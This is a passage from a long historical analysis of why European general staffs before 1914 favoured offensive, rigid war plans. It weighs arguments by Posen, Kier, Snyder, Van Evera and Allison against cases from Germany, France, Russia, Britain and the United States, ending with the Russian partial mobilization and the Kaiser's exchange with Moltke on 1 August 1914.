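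In Germany the strongest pressure for attack came from Hitler, a civilian who wanted conquests. He backed Heinz Guderian and other officers who wanted to concentrate tanks for fast, deep advances, the method that became known as Blitzkrieg. Van Evera describes the German military of the 1930s as much less willing to go to war than the Nazi leadership. The case closely fits the balance-of-power table, since an expansionist government received an offensive doctrine. It provides little evidence of what German officers would have chosen without Hitler's intervention.

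French ministers mostly did not interfere with the army, and it chose a defensive doctrine, often associated with the Maginot Line. If officers naturally prefer attack, it should have chosen an offensive one. Posen's explanation is that France wanted to keep what it had won in 1918, was weaker than Germany in population and industry, and needed time for British help to arrive. Organization theory better explains why the French army changed so little while Germany rearmed. Balance-of-power theory has trouble explaining this, because few governments have had a clearer reason to intervene than the French government had after 1933.

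Posen concluded that balance-of-power theory was more useful than organization theory. Organization theory predicts that officers left to themselves will choose attack, but only the British case clearly supports this prediction, and the French case contradicts it. The three countries are also not a typical sample, because they had just fought the First World War. An army that has lost more than a million men, as the French army had, may distrust attack whatever its usual interests are.

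### French officers and one-year conscripts

In *Imagining war* (1997), Elizabeth Kier also uses the French case to argue more generally that military organizations do not inherently prefer offensive doctrines. An army may want money, independence and predictability, but its officers cannot tell from those goals alone which doctrine will achieve them. They decide using the army's culture, by which she means its shared view of the world and of how to do its job properly. Culture also shapes how they respond to limits that politicians impose, such as the length of military service.

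By the end of the 1920s French politicians had cut conscription to one year, and French officers believed that men with so little training were fit only for defence. They therefore kept the methods of 1918, in a doctrine they called the methodical battle. According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, commanders kept tight control, relied on massed artillery, and attacked only when victory looked overwhelmingly likely, sending infantry forward in short bounds behind heavy tanks.

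One year of service did not force officers to conclude that conscripts must defend. Before 1914, French officers had responded to hurried training with the bayonet charge. Conscripts then served for longer, so the comparison is not exact. Still, one generation of officers in the same army concluded that men with little training must attack, and the next concluded that they must defend, which strongly supports Kier's argument.

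The methodical battle also weakens the argument from uncertainty. If officers want a predictable war, a slow battle under central control suits them at least as well as an invasion does. The French staff wanted predictability as much as Schlieffen's had, and looked for it in defence.

Kier's book argued that French and British doctrine led to defeat in 1940. The historian Douglas Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, replied that the doctrines were sound but the armies failed to carry them out. Even if he is right, Kier's account of where French doctrine came from remains largely intact.

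His other criticism, which Gallo relays and endorses, is that Kier confuses doctrine with strategy, a problem that affects everyone in this debate. The Germans developed mobile warfare in the 1920s for defence, and Hitler later used it to invade his neighbours. An army can use the same way of fighting at home or abroad, and outsiders often cannot tell which it intends. Gallo notes that in the 1980s the Germans thought AirLand Battle, an American doctrine, was aggressive enough to trigger a war, although the US Army had written it to defend West Germany.

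If Porch has the date right, Hitler did not cause the invention of mobile warfare, which weakens Posen's claim that civilians forced the change. The criticism also separates two kinds of offensive preference. Officers may like to move fast, counterattack and keep the initiative, or they may want to cross the border first, and armies in 1914 had both preferences. Wanting control of events explains the first preference fairly well.

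### American strategists, 1995 to 2000

Most arguments about military bias rest on a few famous cases. In his dissertation, *Civil-Military Relations and Strategy*, US Air Force lieutenant colonel Kimminau (2001) tried to measure this bias. He collected what American civilians and officers wrote about strategy between 1995 and 2000, in four areas he called analysis, organization, operations and planning. He then used content analysis, scoring passages by fixed rules so that he could compare the groups statistically. He scored them for offensiveness, treatment of uncertainty and use of history.

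His eight hypotheses came from three questions. Do civilians and officers differ on these traits? Do smaller groups differ, such as the four armed services or civilians inside and outside the defence department? And are any differences stable enough from one subject to another to count as culture?

The officers favoured the offensive significantly more than comparable civilians did, but the gap looked large only in writing about doctrine. On national missile defence, a proposed system for shooting down missiles aimed at the United States, the civilians favoured the offensive more. Kimminau found that civilians were the more offensive group when people discussed whether to do something, and officers were when they discussed how to do it.

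That pattern fits much other evidence. The argument over missile defence in the late 1990s was largely about whether to build it, which may explain the reversal. The pattern also fits Van Evera's rough count of who pressed for war, which includes cases where soldiers held politicians back, such as Marshal Mannerheim in Finland in 1939 and General Badoglio in Italy in 1940. If officers have a bias towards attack, it mainly affects how they plan to fight a war that someone else has decided on.

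In the same study, civilians used history more than officers did and cited the most recent war more often, although people usually accuse generals of preparing for the last war. Civilians also expressed less uncertainty than officers about doctrine but more about missile defence. If doctrine served mainly to cover up doubt, the officers should have sounded more certain about it. Kimminau suggests that people admit more uncertainty about things they feel competent in or responsible for.

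He also found that the Air Force and Navy tended to resemble each other, as did the Army and Marine Corps, and that defence department civilians fell between the officers and other civilians. He thought material resources and social structure could explain the differences as well as culture could, although the result seems to support Kier.

The study has an obvious weakness. The gap between the two groups was largest in writing on doctrine, where their jobs differ most. Officers write doctrine to explain to other officers how to beat an enemy, so it will contain the language of attack whatever they think about strategy. The writers studied also lived in a country that no other power could invade, at a time when it had no serious rival, so the results may not apply to a staff with hostile armies on two borders.

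### Changing doctrine without civilian orders

In Posen's theory, officers may prefer attack and resist change, but civilians will force them to adapt when the danger becomes serious. Gallo tested the claim about civilians by comparing the US Army with the US Marine Corps from the end of the Second World War to 2001.

The US Army changed its doctrine five times in those years, only once during a war, although organization theorists would expect an army at peace to change its doctrine rarely. Three of the changes redefined how the Army would fight. In the 1950s it reorganized its divisions for a battlefield with atomic weapons, in 1976 it adopted a doctrine called Active Defense, and in 1982 it replaced that with AirLand Battle. The other two, on counterinsurgency in the 1960s and on a wider range of missions in 1993 and 2001, changed the Army's principles more than its practice.

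Gallo concludes that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for change. It was not necessary because officers watch foreign threats too, and can respond to them without orders. He says Kimberly Marten Zisk found the same thing in the Soviet Union, where officers revised their ideas after NATO adopted a new strategy in the 1960s. It was not sufficient because an army can accept an order and do little to carry it out. When President Kennedy pressed the Army to prepare for guerrilla wars, it gave the job to its Special Forces, and the rest of the Army treated their work as secondary.

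The replacement of Active Defense shows a preference for attack in an army whose task was to defend. General William DePuy had built the doctrine around using tanks and anti-tank missiles to destroy as many Soviet vehicles as possible. Many officers disliked it, including some who fully agreed that the Army had to prepare for a Soviet invasion, partly because it contained little about manoeuvre or counteroffensives and did not match their idea of war. However, the Army had written this defensive doctrine itself, so any preference its officers had for attack had not prevented the Army from adopting it.

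Gallo's evidence covers two services in one rich country. American services compete with each other for money and missions, a rivalry few European armies faced in 1914, and he found that each consistently tries to gain a monopoly over one kind of warfare. That competition can push a service to change even when no minister is pressing it to.

Military organizations are much harder to change without a threat or a competitor. Fay describes how, when the Soviet Union collapsed, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed cutting the American military by a quarter without changing its structure or doctrine. The other military leaders first objected to the cuts, then accepted them to avoid deeper reforms, and kept a united front against civilian reformers for more than a decade. They kept their doctrine for conventional war and added new information technology to it,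 although the enemy it was meant for no longer existed and the services had good reason to prepare for a wider range of conflicts. Fay recommends more competition between the services.

Desch's *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) offers a reason why civilians were so weak at that moment. Desch judges civilian control by who prevails when civilians and officers disagree, and argues that it is strongest when the main threats are foreign and weakest when they are domestic. Where both kinds of threat are low, as in the United States after the Cold War, control depends on other factors, including the military's doctrine. This argument supports Posen, because ministers have the most reason to intervene when a foreign enemy is dangerous, which is also when officers are most likely to obey them.

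### When the preference gives way

Officers seem to prefer attack more often than chance or circumstances would explain, but the preference is moderate and several things can override it.

One reason is that military services want to grow, and they favour attack when attack is the way to do it. Van Evera collected examples to show that each service backs the policy that justifies its budget, and some of them show a clear preference for defence. In the 1930s the US Navy wanted a forward strategy in East Asia, which needed a large fleet, while the US Army wanted to defend the American continent, which needed large ground forces. In the Cold War the Army was more reluctant than the other services to accept limits on missile defence, because it owned the missile defence systems. In the 1950s the Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet nuclear forces, which took a great many bombers and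 missiles, while the other services were content with a much smaller force.

Officers' beliefs about their own troops can also override the preference for the offensive, as they did in interwar France. A frightened government can do the same, as in Britain. Allies probably matter too. Posen's explanation of the French case depends on France's hope of British help, while France's alliance with Russia before 1914 gave it a reason to attack.

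The theory cannot by itself explain why the German, French and Russian war plans had become more offensive by 1914. Officers wanted money, prestige and independence in the 1880s just as they did in 1914, but all three staffs had held more cautious plans before the ones they used. The theory can explain why so few officers objected to the change. General Michel's defensive ideas gave his colleagues a smaller and less glorious role, so they had little reason to give him the benefit of the doubt.

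Officers' interests explain the preference for attack better than they explain rigid planning. An army that wants to grow has no obvious reason to discard a second plan, since preparing two gives its staff more work and strengthens the case for more troops. Rigidity more likely comes from a wish for certainty. One plan is easier to rehearse than two, and an army that fears confusion in the first days of war may decide that one well-practised plan is safer. The same fear could also make a defensive plan rigid.

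Jack Snyder applied the argument from interests to the German, French and Russian plans in detail and found that it worked differently in each country. One reason to expect this is that some ministers could see more of their generals' planning than others. The correction Posen describes depends on a minister intervening with the help of a dissenting officer, which he cannot do if he has not been shown the plan.

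## How planning staffs shielded their plans from correction

Jack Snyder agreed that officers tend to prefer attack, but he asked how plans based on this preference survived years of staff work that kept turning up evidence against them. He answered in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), a book about French, German and Russian planning, and in an article the same year. According to the summary in Knowledge Should Be Free's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (2021), the article argues that armies work better on the attack than on the defence, so staffs everywhere lean towards attacking. Whether that leaning becomes national policy depends on relations between officers and the civilian government, because where those have broken down nobody outside the army can object. Weak civilian control is therefore a permissive cause, which removes the people who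 might have stopped a bad plan but gives nobody a reason to attack.

Snyder also had a view of how planners reason when nobody checks them, and he titled one of his chapters on Germany "The 'Necessary' Is Possible". A planner who believes that only a quick victory can save his country finds it hard to conclude that a quick victory is out of reach, because he would then have no plan to offer. So he looks for reasons why it will work. This can happen even if he does not want conquests. The bookseller Akademika describes Snyder's thesis as covering staffs whose only motive was self-defence.

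### The German war games

Unlike the elder Moltke, Schlieffen, who became chief of staff in 1891, believed that a staff could plan a whole campaign in advance. He would not consider Moltke's late proposal for a defensive stand in the west. According to Snyder, Schlieffen got the post because he was next in line, and the civilian leaders had not approved or even read his plans.

Schlieffen simplified the problem by planning to fight one enemy at a time. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) describes how he wanted to defeat the first in a single battle of annihilation modelled on Cannae, where Hannibal surrounded and destroyed a Roman army in 216 BC. The staff could then promise victory, provided everyone kept strictly to the plan.

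He tested his ideas in war games, in which officers play the opposing commanders on a map while a senior officer sets each side's starting forces and judges the result of each clash. Such a game can expose a weakness that nobody had noticed, but the senior officer can also decide the outcome beforehand by how large a force he gives each side.

Snyder argues that the German staff had warning from its own war games that the French could defeat Schlieffen's offensive by moving troops by rail against his right wing, which is roughly what Joffre did in 1914. Around 1900 the staff also found that even a small German force could stop a French attack. This favoured the elder Moltke's approach, since holding the west with few troops would free the rest to fight in the east, but the staff went on planning to attack France. Schlieffen also noticed how strong the defence was in Manchuria, and concluded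 that attackers would have to try harder.

In 1912 the Austrians complained that Germany meant to give them too little help against Russia. The German staff responded with a war game in which the German army attacked Russia first, and the French overran Alsace-Lorraine before the Germans could reach Moscow. But the organizers had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the attacking side and cut the German defenders to an unrealistically small number. Adding the Belgians unfairly weakened the case for the eastern plan, because Belgium had little reason to fight unless German armies marched through it, and they would do that only under the western plan.

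An officer could have defended the 1912 game as a test of the worst case, and the staff did sometimes test the western plan severely. Annika Mombauer, in a chapter of the book edited by Ehlert and colleagues, describes a 1906 staff exercise in which the French attacked in the south. The younger Moltke concluded that in that case the German right wing could not win a quick victory on its way through Belgium, because most of the French army would be elsewhere. He therefore assigned a corps to defend upper Alsace for the first time in the 1908–9 deployment plan, and the last plan before the war put eight corps on the left wing. He wrote that there was no point in marching on through Belgium in strength if the main French army was advancing in Lorraine.

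Snyder's account of a staff that ignored or rigged its tests is therefore too simple. Moltke's officers corrected the plan when that meant moving corps from one wing to the other. They do not seem to have used the same result to ask whether Germany should open the war by attacking France.

The German navy also failed to correct its planning, even after a war game that was apparently honest. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had built the fleet for one decisive battle near Heligoland, assuming that the British would blockade the German coast at close range. In 1912 the British began planning a distant blockade instead. Stein reports that in 1913 the head of the admiralty staff, Hugo von Pohl, played out an attack on the Royal Navy in British waters, and the game ended with the destruction of the German fleet. Nobody then worked out another plan.

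### Doubts that stayed inside the staff

Schlieffen and Moltke both knew the main weaknesses of the western offensive. Germany had too few troops, its armies might outrun their supplies, invading Belgium might bring in new enemies, and the Russians might attack before Paris fell. Snyder found these worries in early versions of the plan but not in later ones, although nobody had resolved them. The 1905 memorandum, translated in German History in Documents and Images, is similarly confident in places. Schlieffen expected nothing worse than protests if his armies entered Luxembourg, and thought a treaty with the Dutch was possible.

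More doubt survived than Snyder suggests. Schlieffen implicitly admitted a shortage of divisions by including far more in his memorandum than Germany had. Moltke wrote objections in the margins of Schlieffen's papers. He was not certain that the French would stay on the defensive. When Schlieffen claimed in December 1912 that the Russians would wait for a decision in the west before moving, Moltke noted that Russia would mobilize its whole army and face Germany at once.

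Few people outside the staff would have read those notes. That December, Moltke wrote to the chancellor that Germany could hope for a quick decision against France. He compared the march through Belgium with a frontal attack on the French fortresses, and ruled out an invasion of Russia because it would have no foreseeable end. A chancellor who accepted those options would naturally choose Belgium. To question the options themselves, he would have had to ask why Germany needed a quick decision on either front, and the obvious person to ask was Moltke.

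### What the chancellor knew about Belgium and Liège

Bethmann Hollweg certainly knew that the army would invade Belgium, because Moltke told him so plainly in the same letter and added that British troops, and probably Belgian ones, would fight. Other civilians knew as well. According to Knowledge Should Be Free, Bethmann's predecessor, Bernhard von Bülow, deferred to Schlieffen when he learned of the plan, and Jagow, who became foreign secretary after Moltke's letter, dropped the subject when Moltke sent him a memorandum.

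Some 600,000 men, with their horses and supplies, had to enter Belgium through a gap a few kilometres wide, and the fortress at Liège blocked their way. Mombauer shows that by 1910 the staff had a plan to seize it in a surprise attack, and that the troops had to strike as early as possible, preferably before any declaration of war. Historians have often written that the staff kept this plan from the chancellor until the last days of July 1914, but the evidence for that is thinner than the evidence about Belgium. In the passage Mombauer quotes from his December 1912 letter, Moltke discusses the invasion but not Liège or the timing of the attack. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

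If the claim is right, the staff hid the detail that mattered most to a diplomat. A chancellor who knew only that the army would go through Belgium could assume he had a week or two after mobilization to negotiate, while trains moved the troops, but the plan for Liège left him almost no time.

There is better evidence that some officers wanted to limit what politicians could do. Georg von Waldersee, who said he had helped draw up the deployment plan, wrote in September 1914 that the staff dropped the eastern deployment partly in the hope of stopping politicians from interfering at the last minute. He also gave a military reason, that the army should avoid half measures and be strong in one place. The deployment orders for 1913–14 give another reason, that Germany could not expect to fight Russia alone given the mood in France. That forecast was reasonable, but a staff can keep a plan for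 an unlikely war with some extra work each year. Waldersee's remark helps explain why the officers did not think this plan was worth the work.

The staff's admirers kept defending the plan after Germany lost the war. General Hermann von Kuhl insisted in 1920 that Schlieffen's plan would inevitably have brought victory if his successors had followed it. Officers who criticized it struggled to get a hearing, and the national archive restricted access to the files. When a retired general asked the archive in 1934 to publish Schlieffen's last memorandum, its director, Wolfgang Foerster, refused because publication would damage Germany's position on war guilt. The archive also wanted to keep details secret because the army was still planning in Schlieffen's spirit.

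### France and the fight over short service

Most French officers in the 1870s were monarchists or Bonapartists serving a republic. Republican politicians feared a coup, while officers feared that the politicians would ruin the army by cutting military service from seven years to three. The officer Georges Gilbert argued for an offensive strategy partly to protect long service, since everyone agreed that only disciplined, long-serving soldiers could attack. For a while the two sides compromised. Civilian leaders such as Léon Gambetta and Charles de Freycinet supported the army on funding and discipline, and the army accepted three-year service and war plans that mixed defence with attack.

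The Dreyfus affair ended this truce. In 1894 a military court convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish artillery officer, of spying for Germany, and senior officers fought for years to protect the verdict although he was innocent. The affair convinced Republicans that the army obeyed nobody and officers that politicians wanted to run it. A new war minister, Louis André, chose commanders for their politics and reduced officers' powers of discipline. Governments of those years also cut compulsory military service to two years and wanted reservists to play a larger part in war. Officers around Colonel Louis de Grandmaison then revived Gilbert's ideas. Snyder titled his chapter on this period "Offensive Strategy as an Institutional Defense".

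General Michel's plan of 1911 offended these officers both by holding a line along the Belgian border and by using reservists beside the regulars to man it. StrategyPage's *Planning for "The Day"* traces his fall to the uproar over the reservists. The idea was defensible, since the German staff gave its Seventh Army one reserve corps alongside three active ones. But if Michel was right, short-service soldiers were good enough, and the officers lost their best argument against the politicians. The government abolished his post as vice president of the Superior War Council. On 28 July 1911 it appointed Joffre to the new post of chief of the general staff, who would automatically command in war. According to Roads to the Great War (2024), the council rarely questioned Joffre's decisions after that and never rejected one.

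Snyder's account of France is attractive because the offensive plan came after the quarrel, and the more balanced plans came while relations were good. Two parts of it are less convincing. If the doctrine of attack was largely a way to train conscripts quickly, as Cosson found, officers were telling politicians that attacks needed long service while teaching attacks to men who served only two years. They may have done both, since the speeches and the drill had different audiences, but the drill makes it harder to believe that the doctrine was meant to secure long service. And when France returned to three-year service in 1913, Germany had just passed two laws enlarging its army, so many deputies could have voted for the third year without caring what Grandmaison taught.

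It is also hard to call the French government weak. Ministers removed Michel and chose Joffre, whom Cosson describes as politically moderate. When Joffre proposed a first strike into Belgium to forestall the Germans, he found no political support, because it would have ended France's hope of British help, and he dropped the idea. From 1911 to 1913 the government and the general staff also agreed, unusually, on pressing Russia for a simultaneous offensive against Germany. French civilians controlled the part of the plan that concerned Britain and were content with most of the rest.

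### Two offensives in Russia

In Russia, two groups of generals each wanted to attack a different enemy, and Snyder argues that nobody above them made them choose. Alekseev, who was responsible for the Austrian front, wanted to march into Austria-Hungary. Danilov, who was working to tighten the alliance with France, wanted to march into East Prussia. Each man's view matched his post, but Snyder thinks they held these views before they got the posts, so the posts cannot be the whole explanation.

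Sergeev lists Danilov among the critics of the defensive plan of 1910, while Snyder treats that plan as Danilov's own. In Snyder's reading, Danilov's pessimism about Russia's chances against Germany led him first to favor defense and later a risky offensive. In 1910 he thought Russia could not beat the Germans and should stay back. By 1913 he thought Russia could not beat them without France, and so had to attack before France collapsed. Snyder believes the same urgency led to the decision to send two armies into East Prussia by separate routes, which made it easier for the Germans to defeat them one at a time.

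Most of the field commanders backed Alekseev, partly because the ground towards Austria was flat and the objectives were clear. The general staff backed Danilov, as did Iakov Zhilinskii, who had made the arrangements with Joffre. The generals settled the matter among themselves at a meeting on 5 March 1912. Roads to the Great War explains that the tsar approved two variants of the plan that June, and that the army could wait until the ninth day of mobilization to make the final choice between them.

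Sergeev's figures show how small an advantage the compromise left the Russians on each front. They planned to use 728 battalions against Austria-Hungary, and their intelligence officers estimated Austrian strength at 625 to 673, a Russian advantage of 8 to 16 per cent. In East Prussia in 1914 the Russians had seventeen and a half infantry divisions to the Germans' fifteen, or 17 per cent more, counting all divisions as equal. They had far more cavalry, but cavalry could do little against entrenched infantry. Even in Van Evera's example of easy conquest, an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's strength. The Russians might have come closer to that ratio on one front if they had defended on the other.

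The Russian planners argued that the main German army would be busy in France at first and that the Austrians were weaker than the figures implied. The staff had tested its plans in war games. According to *Documents of strategic war games of the Russian General Staff 1906–1914* (Alpeev, 2023), the records of those games help explain the defeat in East Prussia and reveal planning errors. The Russian staff, like the German one, therefore had evidence it could have learned more from.

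Alliance commitments weaken Snyder's explanation of the northern attack. France wanted one, and a powerful civilian war cabinet in St Petersburg might have ordered it for that reason, which would fit Sagan's argument. But Russia did not do everything France asked. The French repeatedly requested an early advance from Poland towards Berlin, and no Russian plan included one. Russia could refuse its ally when its generals were united, but they were divided over East Prussia and Galicia, so Russia attacked both.

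### Four habits and three different results

Planners in all three countries simplified their problem, kept critics out or worked without them, explained away bad news, and assumed that what they needed was possible, though in different ways and to different degrees.

| | Germany | France | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying | One enemy at a time, beaten in one great battle | Attack as the answer to most situations | Two campaigns planned side by side |
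| Outside critics | Chancellor knew of the invasion, perhaps not of Liège | Ministers involved, but Michel removed | Tsar approved a bargain the generals had made |
| Unwelcome evidence | Some games weighted in favour of the western plan, others used to adjust it | Losses in Manchuria read as a lesson about morale | Narrow margins of strength accepted as enough |
| What had to be possible | Defeating France in about six weeks | Winning in Lorraine while Russia attacked | Winning on two fronts while France held out |

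The Russian case fits the pattern least well. Russian planners were divided, and each side often heard the other's objections, but nobody had the authority to act on them. Members of the German staff largely agreed with one another, so the danger was that nobody with a different view would ever see the calculations.

The results differed too. German planners had a single plan, French ministers gave Joffre more freedom than any of his predecessors, and Russian generals kept more aims than they had troops for. Shielding a staff from criticism lets the people who dominate it have their way, but does not by itself produce a rigid plan. In Germany, those people wanted one plan that politicians could not easily alter.

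### Could civilians have corrected the plans?

Snyder, as quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan*, wrote that civilian oversight in Germany was minimal and that war planning belonged to the General Staff alone. In Stein's account, by contrast, year after year chancellors refused the army the troops it asked for. They rejected the elder Moltke's calls for preventive war in 1875 and 1887, and Schlieffen probably lost his job for urging one in 1905. They voluntarily deferred to the staff only on operational plans, which they explicitly approved.

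This looks more like a gap in control than weak control overall. Ministers decided how many soldiers Germany would have, and the staff decided what those soldiers would attempt. Only the emperor had the job of checking whether the two decisions agreed, and he was not up to it.

Writing in the 1950s, the historian Gerhard Ritter thought the staff bore only the smaller share of the blame, because the political leaders had accepted the plan without even properly discussing its consequences. FPRI's *The Outbreak of the First World War* goes further and argues that the leaders of Germany and Austria-Hungary chose offensives because these served their political ambitions. If this is right, there was little for civilians to correct. Snyder replies that the plans did not suit the diplomats, who wanted limited successes, as in Morocco. Bethmann Hollweg's consent in 1912 is hard to explain as calculated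 ambition, since the plan would probably add Britain to Germany's enemies.

The elder Moltke is also a problem for Snyder's argument, because he had at least as much independence from civilians as Schlieffen and used it to plan cautiously. Newer research makes the contrast less sharp. Snyder wrote before historians could use the planning papers that the Soviet Union returned in 1988, and Robert Foley, in the volume from Ehlert and colleagues, accepts Zuber's finding that Schlieffen kept a workable eastern deployment among his annual plans in the 1890s. So the German plan became rigid in stages, under two chiefs of staff, while civilian control stayed about as weak as before. Lack of oversight explains why nobody reversed the change, but the change itself came from the judgments of Schlieffen and the younger Moltke.

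Posen described how a minister and a dissenting officer corrected a military plan in Britain in the 1930s. France is the most discouraging case because it had both in 1911 and still kept a flawed plan. The dissenter was the army's senior general, and he had identified the route the Germans would take. The government could have backed him, but it sided with his colleagues, who had the support of far more officers and a plan that promised to keep the Germans off French soil.

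A German chancellor would have had an even harder task, because he had no one like Michel to consult. Bethmann Hollweg could have objected to the invasion of Belgium when Moltke wrote to him in December 1912, and insisted that the staff keep its eastern deployment plan up to date. Four months later Moltke's officers stopped work on that plan. After that, a chancellor who rejected the western plan would have needed railway timetables that nobody had written.

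## Timetables, routines and missing options in the July crisis

During the July crisis of 1914, two governments asked their armies to make movements that nobody had planned. On 28 July Russia's ministers announced that they would mobilize against Austria-Hungary but not Germany. On 1 August the Kaiser told Moltke to send the German army east and not attack France. In both cases officers replied that it could not be done. By the night of 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France, Belgium and Britain.

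The historian A. J. P. Taylor called this "war by timetable". The popular historian Barbara Tuchman wrote that Europe's leaders tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) reopened the question as part of a debate about who was responsible for the war.

### How routines limit a government

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Graham Allison (1968) offered a theory of how officials find themselves with so few choices. He used three models to explain the crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. One treats each government as a single person who picks the best means to his ends. Another treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs. The organizational-process model starts from the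 fact that presidents and ministers cannot move ships or regiments themselves. They depend on large organizations, which can act on a large scale only because thousands of people have rehearsed the same standard operating procedures.

A government's choices in a crisis are therefore mostly the routines its organizations have already prepared. In *Essence of Decision*, the 1971 book that grew out of the article, Allison wrote that existing equipment, people and routines "exhaust the range of buttons that leaders can push", and that leaders do not always realize this. Organizations also tend to follow their usual routines in unusual circumstances. Soviet crews laid out their missile sites in Cuba in their usual pattern. They may have had sound engineering reasons, but Allison's model suggests that they were simply building sites the way they always did.

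The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond (1992) thought Allison had underrated organizations. Simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour, as in chess, where six kinds of piece with a few legal moves each allow more games than anyone could ever play. An organization can also be cleverer than its members, because it can divide a problem among specialists or assign several teams to the same part of it, as the US Navy did when it developed the Polaris missile. By this argument, a railway section of trained officers should be good at assembling new timetables from parts of old ones.

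The course of the war partly supports them. Joffre's staff improvised large railway movements against the German right wing within weeks of the outbreak. But those trains carried complete divisions, and an army that is still assembling is much harder to redirect. Routines matter most during assembly, which is when ministers in 1914 wanted to change them.

Other critics doubted that the missile crisis supports the model at all. David Welch questioned how tightly routines bind leaders who are determined to override them. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book, which Allison wrote with Philip Zelikow, and argued that it neither explained the crisis nor solved some of the first edition's conceptual problems.

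The Cuban missile crisis ended without a war, so it cannot show that routines cause wars. In *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, Levy (1986) examined whether they do. Answering that question requires more evidence than Allison needed, because a missing option helps cause a war only if leaders would have used it and their opponents would then have held back.

When an officer says "it cannot be done," the railways may really be unable to do it, he may be exaggerating the difficulty because he dislikes the idea, or the task may be impossible now only because his own staff decided years earlier not to prepare for it. Allison's organizational model covers the third case and some instances of the first, but deliberate exaggeration is closer to his model of bargaining among officials.

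### Russia's partial mobilization

The sequence of events matters here. Most of the times below come from Van Evera's lecture notes and his 1984 article.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Russian ministers agree in principle to mobilize against Austria-Hungary if it attacks Serbia |
| 25 July, 4 p.m. | Russia secretly begins preliminary measures against both Austria-Hungary and Germany. France begins its own the same day |
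| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. Russia announces a partial mobilization for the next day |
| 29 July, about 9 p.m. | The tsar cancels an order for general mobilization minutes before it goes out. The partial one goes ahead |
| 30 July, 2:55 a.m. | Bethmann Hollweg presses Vienna to accept a compromise |
| 30 July, 1 p.m. | Moltke demands an end to the peace effort |
| 30 July, 4 to 6 p.m. | The tsar agrees to general mobilization and the army sends out the orders |
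| 31 July, 11:45 a.m. | Berlin receives reliable confirmation, and orders preliminary mobilization at 1 p.m. |
| 1 August | Germany orders full mobilization |

Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister, wanted a partial mobilization of thirteen army corps to warn Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. The chief of the general staff, General Nikolai Yanushkevich, accepted the idea on 24 July without telling the ministers that no plan for it existed. Van Evera suspects in his lecture notes that the officers manipulated the civilians into agreeing to military measures. But Yanushkevich had held his post for only a few months and may not yet have known his own mobilization schedule well.

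General Anton Denikin later called the scheme "pure improvisation". The warnings came after the ministers had made their announcement. Sukhomlinov, the war minister, told the tsar that after a partial mobilization the army would need a long time to restore normal conditions for any further mobilization. Yanushkevich went further and told Sazonov that a general mobilization "could not be put into operation" once a partial one had begun. A foreign ministry official told the French ambassador much the same, adding that Russia could not defend its frontiers in Poland and East Prussia if Germany joined in.

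Mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone posed a real technical problem for Russia. Schedule 19 assumed a war against Germany as well, and its two variants used the same depots, reservists and railway lines. Russian Poland also bordered both countries. Leaving it out of a partial mobilization would have weakened any campaign against the Austrians, and including it would have alarmed Berlin.

Sukhomlinov predicted a delay, while Yanushkevich said that general mobilization would be impossible. Yanushkevich's warning, as he gave it, was too strong. The partial order went out on the night of 29 July and the general order less than a day later, yet the general mobilization worked, and Russian armies crossed into East Prussia in August. This was only a slight test of his claim, because few reservists can have travelled far in those hours. A week of partial mobilization might have done much more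 damage.

Historians disagree about whether the officers knew that. Van Evera cites L. C. F. Turner for the view that they exaggerated, and refers readers to Dominic Lieven for the opposing view. There is good evidence, at least, that Sukhomlinov said different things to different people. Trachtenberg, drawing on Lieven, describes him taking a hard line in official meetings during the crisis while making sure, through informal channels, that Sazonov learned how weak the army was. A minister who heard only one version could not judge what the railways could do.

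The staff's lack of a plan is harder to excuse. In November 1912, during the Balkan Wars, Russian leaders had already argued about mobilizing against Austria-Hungary. Sukhomlinov favoured it, but the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, opposed it because he thought it could start a general war. So the staff had some twenty months' notice that a government might ask for this option again. Van Evera suggests that the officers feared ministers might use such a plan, but he cites no Russian remark like Waldersee's about stopping politicians from interfering.

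A ready-made plan might not have kept the peace either. The German foreign secretary, Jagow, told the Entente powers on 27 July that Germany would accept a Russian mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone, but on 29 July he told the Russians that it would force Germany to mobilize. Van Evera concludes that Germany apparently decided to attack after learning of the partial mobilization and before it knew of the general one, so he calls the role of the "inflexible" Russian plans "overblown".

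But the same news also had the effect Sazonov wanted. In Trachtenberg's account, Bethmann Hollweg had believed the Russians were bluffing until the partial mobilization persuaded him otherwise. In the early hours of 30 July he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Van Evera's notes give other possible reasons for the change, including a warning from London that had arrived at 9:12 the previous evening. If Trachtenberg is right, the news influenced the chancellor for about ten hours, until Moltke intervened. That is some evidence that Russia lost something by abandoning partial mobilization, though much less than in the popular story.

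### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

Late in the afternoon of 1 August, shortly after the Kaiser signed the mobilization order, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. He suggested that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral too, if Germany did not attack in the west. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke to march the whole army east. Moltke refused. In Van Evera's account, taken from Tuchman, Moltke said that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised", and that the Kaiser would have a disorganized mob with no supply arrangements.

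This was largely true as an answer to the order he had received. Since April 1913 the staff had not kept up a timetable for sending the army east. A single corps filled about 140 trains, and each train needed a line, a time, a platform long enough to unload horses and guns, and food for the men when they arrived. Nobody could have worked that out for the whole army in one night.

But Moltke also refused something less drastic than the order. On the evening of 1 August the main movement to the frontier had not begun, so half the army was not yet at risk of being stranded on the wrong railway lines. The first official day of mobilization was 2 August. For several days most trains would be carrying reservists to their depots, and the large transports to the border started around 6 August.

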